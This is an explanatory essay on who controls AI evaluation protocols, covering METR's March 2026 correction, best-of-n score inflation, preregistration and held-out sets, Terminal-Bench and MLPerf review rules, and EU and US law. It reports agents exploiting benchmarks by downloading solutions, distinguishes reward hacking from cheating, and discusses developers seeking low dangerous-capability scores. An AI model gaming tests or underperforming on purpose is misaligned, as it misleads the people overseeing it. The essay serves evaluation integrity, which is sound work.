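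METR also didn't give the correction its own version number. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still calls the current method Time Horizon 1.1 and records the change in a dated list of updates. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the page on 20 February, eleven days before the correction, so the model's "Time Horizon 1.1" result could refer to either of two numbers unless the citation includes a date.

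## Who may change a protocol, and what holds them to it?

METR was right to correct its published results in March 2026, because the old calculation contained a mistake. But anyone who can change a protocol after seeing the scores can also change it to get the result they want, sometimes without noticing.

### How equally good settings produce a winner

Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on a benchmark of 100 items, with one run for each prompt. The prompts are equally good, and with any of them the model has a 50% chance of solving each item. The standard deviation of a run's score is √(0.25 / 100), or 5 points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the best run is

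50 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 57.7%.

There is about an even chance that at least one prompt scores 58% or more. An evaluator who publishes only the best run will seem to have found a prompt that suits the model, but the same prompt would average 50% on new items. The whole 7.7-point gain would disappear, whereas the lead in the earlier example of unequal tuning survived on new items because some configurations really were better.

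In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score, and the lowest of the ten runs averages 42.3%. Repeating a single protocol can have the same effect. If a model's true score is exactly at a safety threshold, about half of all runs will fall below it, and the chance that at least one of three runs will is 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5%. METR (2024) addresses this in an example protocol for testing whether models could cause serious harm by acting autonomously. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the evaluator must either treat the model as above the threshold or run all the tasks again and correct the statistics for early stopping.

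Honest debugging can bias a score too. An evaluator who looks for faults only in failed trials will mostly find faults that lowered the score. Under METR's protocol, someone reads the transcript of every run that fell short of full marks, which makes sense when underestimating a model is the main danger. Terminal-Bench instead uses its judge model on successful trials to catch illegitimate ones. For a comparison between models, somebody should read a sample of both failed and successful trials.

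### From the plan to the final report

A protocol needs an owner, a named person who approves changes and answers for them. The owner should have nothing to gain from a particular score. If the Ledger-60 team had also built the agent it was testing, someone outside the team would need to decide whether the two-hour limit was too short.

The next step is to fix the protocol before the run. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-phase procedure for this. In the first three phases, the evaluators set their goals, choose their methods and analysis, and write a project plan. They then preregister the plan by filing it in a repository that records the date and time. After collecting and analysing the data, they file a final report beside the plan and explain every deviation from it. They can make the registration public or show it only to a review board or another trusted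 party.

Evaluators can still change a preregistered protocol. Carro and colleagues consider a deviation completely acceptable if the evaluators can explain it clearly. Preregistration lets readers tell a planned analysis from one devised after seeing the data. An evaluator could still run the test first and register the plan afterwards. Asking reviewers to comment on the plan makes this harder, because if they require even a small change, the finished work no longer matches the plan.

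There is little direct evidence of how well preregistration works for AI. Carro and colleagues report that it tends to reduce false positives in other sciences, but they demonstrate their own procedure using five existing studies and one hypothetical case, not evaluations that followed it from the start. They also consider it a poor fit for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods.

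The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes an extra step in preregistration, in which evaluators review and approve a draft report of the results before they start work with the model. A draft with blanks for the numbers makes it harder to leave out a measure that turns out badly.

Evaluators still need to try out prompts and settings, but should do so on items that don't count towards the final score. The network suggests three separate sets: 2 to 5 items for exploring by hand, 70 to 80% of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the reported result. Nobody should look at the last set until the tuning is over. In the ten-prompt example, the winning prompt would still look good on the tuning items, but its published score would come from the last set and average 50%.

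This protection makes the score less precise. If a benchmark has 500 items and the evaluator keeps 125 for the final test, the standard error of a single run rises from at most 2.2 points to at most 4.5. Ledger-60 would have only 12 to 18 items left. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more, so a very large benchmark can keep a greater share for the final test. For a small benchmark, writing extra tasks for tuning, which METR expects teams to do anyway, seems better than giving up three quarters of the test.

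Someone will probably have to depart from the protocol during the run. Evaluators should log every deviation with its reason, as in Inspect, and record whether the person who proposed it had seen any scores. The network advises labelling every log as debugging, development or final test. If evaluators add the label before the run starts, nobody can later dismiss a disappointing final run as debugging.

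A second person should review the change, ideally without knowing whether it would raise the score. This is possible when the reason given is "the package server was down for an hour", but not when it is "the score looked too low". The old version and its results should stay available. Then, if the change turns out to favour one model, readers can see the earlier ranking and another team can measure the change's effect.

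### Who decides in practice

On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, the maintainers set the protocol and competitors must follow it. For version 2.1, Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* requires at least five trials per task, on the right task versions, with no changes to the time limits or resources. Software checks these points, a language model examines the transcripts, and administrators review the entry before publishing it. The submitted runs become public, and competitors generally can't edit or delete them.

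The maintainers had tightened their rules after several incidents on the version 2.0 leaderboard and an earlier one. Terminal-Bench distinguishes cheating, in which a competitor alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about particular tasks, from reward hacking, in which the model itself exploits a loophole. OpenBlock Labs, the company that had used longer time limits, also stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. The maintainers removed the entry, and the company apologised publicly. QuantFlow uploaded each task's tests along with its agent, which it called an accident. The maintainers took it off the leaderboard but allowed it to resubmit. When ForgeCode's agent downloaded solutions from the internet, the maintainers set the scores of those trials to zero.

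Competitors can challenge such findings, but Terminal-Bench names no outside body to hear the challenge, and its own team decides who may resubmit after cheating. Competitors could also submit only their best run, because Harbor's guide doesn't require them to disclose how many others they made. With 89 tasks and five trials each, the standard deviation of a score is at most 2.4 points, so submitting the best of five complete runs would raise the score by at most 2.8 points on average.

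Terminal-Bench's maintainers change its tasks in public. For version 4.0, they published their decisions on which reported problems were real and their reviews of the repairs. Some of those involved have a stake in the results. Terminal-Bench reports that Z.ai's work contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs in version 2.1, and Z.ai, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX AI helped pay for the 4.0 leaderboard's runs. The repairs in version 2.1 barely changed the ranking, so there is no obvious sign of distortion. But a public record protects against biased repairs only if someone without a stake in the results reads it.

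MLPerf, an older set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, gives much more power to the competitors. Under its rules as of May 2024, working groups choose the benchmarks, by vote if necessary. On the standard schedule, they finish the code 16 weeks before the submission date, and may then fix bugs for 12 weeks. For the last four weeks, nobody may change the code.

Each competitor has to review at least one rival's entry. An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. A committee tries to reach agreement, and if it can't, each competing organisation has one vote, even on its own entry. The last resort for breaking a tie is a random number generator. If the committee upholds an objection, the competitor has to fix the entry, move it to a division with looser rules, or withdraw it.

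MLPerf describes this as a balance of interests. Competitors know enough to spot an unfair trick and have a reason to look for one. However, people who only use the results have no vote, and the committee's discussions are confidential. Competitors also see all of one another's code during the review, and an AI developer might not agree to share its own scaffold this way.

The results and code become public at the end, but any member of MLCommons, the organisation behind MLPerf, can still object afterwards. A committee can appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow competitors to make comparisons only between versions that MLCommons has declared compatible.

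METR's example protocol is for developers that decide in advance which precautions each score will trigger. METR expects that when a model reaches a threshold, the right response will often be to pause and build better tests. The protocol would therefore change just when the developer has the most to gain from a lower score. METR recognises this danger and wants independent experts, and where possible the public, to examine the new tests.

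METR also describes three ways to check that a developer has really tried to bring out a model's abilities. Outside evaluators can do that work themselves, or they can examine the developer's report. Otherwise, the developer can state publicly that it did its best, and everyone else has to rely on a whistleblower to speak up if the statement is misleading.

A developer that tests its own model under its own rules can change those rules at any time. Carro and colleagues reviewed reports that some of the largest developers published with recent models and found very little about why the companies had chosen their benchmarks or whether they had left others out. A critic can run a separate test once the model is available, but can't make the company rerun or withdraw its own.

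| Arrangement | Who can change the protocol | Who checks a result | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | The maintainers, after public review | Software, a judge model and the administrators | The maintainers |
| MLPerf | Working groups of members | Rival competitors | A committee, then a vote of the competitors |
| METR's example protocol | The developer, ideally with outside scrutiny | Outside evaluators or the developer | Not specified |
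| A developer's private test | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside the company, unless a law applies |

### Checking a test that has to stay secret

Publishing every item, transcript and program would make checking easier, but it can spoil the test. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions were public. In tests of weapons knowledge, the questions and correct answers may themselves be dangerous.

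Keeping test tasks secret prevents models from scoring well on memorised answers, but it doesn't prevent artificially low scores. METR points out that a developer who wants a low score doesn't need to know the tasks, because most models do badly on long autonomous work unless somebody adapts them to it. METR therefore doesn't consider secrecy an especially high priority, and thinks evaluators will always need some way to check the developer's effort.

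One compromise is to show the secret files to an auditor, who can read the items, rerun the grader and compare the log of deviations with the transcripts. The transcripts can show problems that are not visible in the scores. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives an example from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in which researchers used a language model to check full transcripts against a list of rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

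The public still has to trust the auditor, and the auditor sees only what the evaluator hands over. If the evaluator deletes an unfavourable run, the remaining files may show no trace of it. Comparing the tokens used in the declared runs with the tokens the model provider billed might reveal the missing run.

An evaluator can also publish a digest of each secret file before the run, so that anyone who later obtains the file can confirm that nobody has changed it. An audit can show whether the questions are sensible and the grader works, which a digest can't. If the auditor publishes the digest of the file they examined, the public can compare it with the evaluator's to confirm that the file is the same.

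The evaluator must add a long random string to any short file before computing its digest, because someone could otherwise guess the contents from the digest. An answer key for ten questions with four options each has only 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible versions, and an ordinary computer can calculate all their digests in seconds. The evaluator must also register only one protocol for each evaluation. Otherwise they could publish the digests of ten protocols and later reveal only the one that gave the best result.

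MLPerf limits how long a company can keep its benchmark software private. A company with new hardware can enter results from private software if it identifies the software by a checksum, a short code computed from the software's files. It must then make the software available, normally by the next round or so, and submit a result at least as good as the original. If it doesn't, MLPerf marks the original result as invalid.

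### What the law requires

Companies can follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may use other methods. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or access to a model. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It often sets the state of the art as the minimum standard for assessing that risk.

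As the International Network notes, Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test supports its own conclusion), external validity (the conclusion holds outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can get the same result).

The chapter's Measure 10.1 covers the documentation that the AI Act requires for these models in Section 2 of Annex XI, according to the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. The annex requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria and metrics. It doesn't mention inference settings or saved transcripts, and it doesn't require developers to choose their criteria before the run. The reproducibility requirement is more demanding in practice, because nobody can reproduce a result without knowing most of the settings.

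In the United States, New York and California require the same published frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *California SB 53* (2025) is already in force, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties fall on developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the New York text, these companies must:

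- publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and use third parties to do so
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
- publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model, and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved
- describe and justify any redactions in these documents, and keep the unredacted information for five years
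- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months

They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about their compliance with the framework.

The New York text doesn't require developers to record the settings of an evaluation, keep its transcripts or register a plan. The five-year rule covers only information that a company has redacted from a published document, not the records of the evaluation as a whole.

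The version the governor first signed was stricter. The National Law Review reports that this version required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to have annual independent audits. The legislature then repealed and replaced that article of the law. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Under *The FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in Congress, licensed independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and governance are adequate.

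If a large developer breaks its own published framework, New York's law lets the attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that included its rules for changing evaluation protocols in the framework would therefore risk a penalty for breaking them, but the law doesn't require it to include them.
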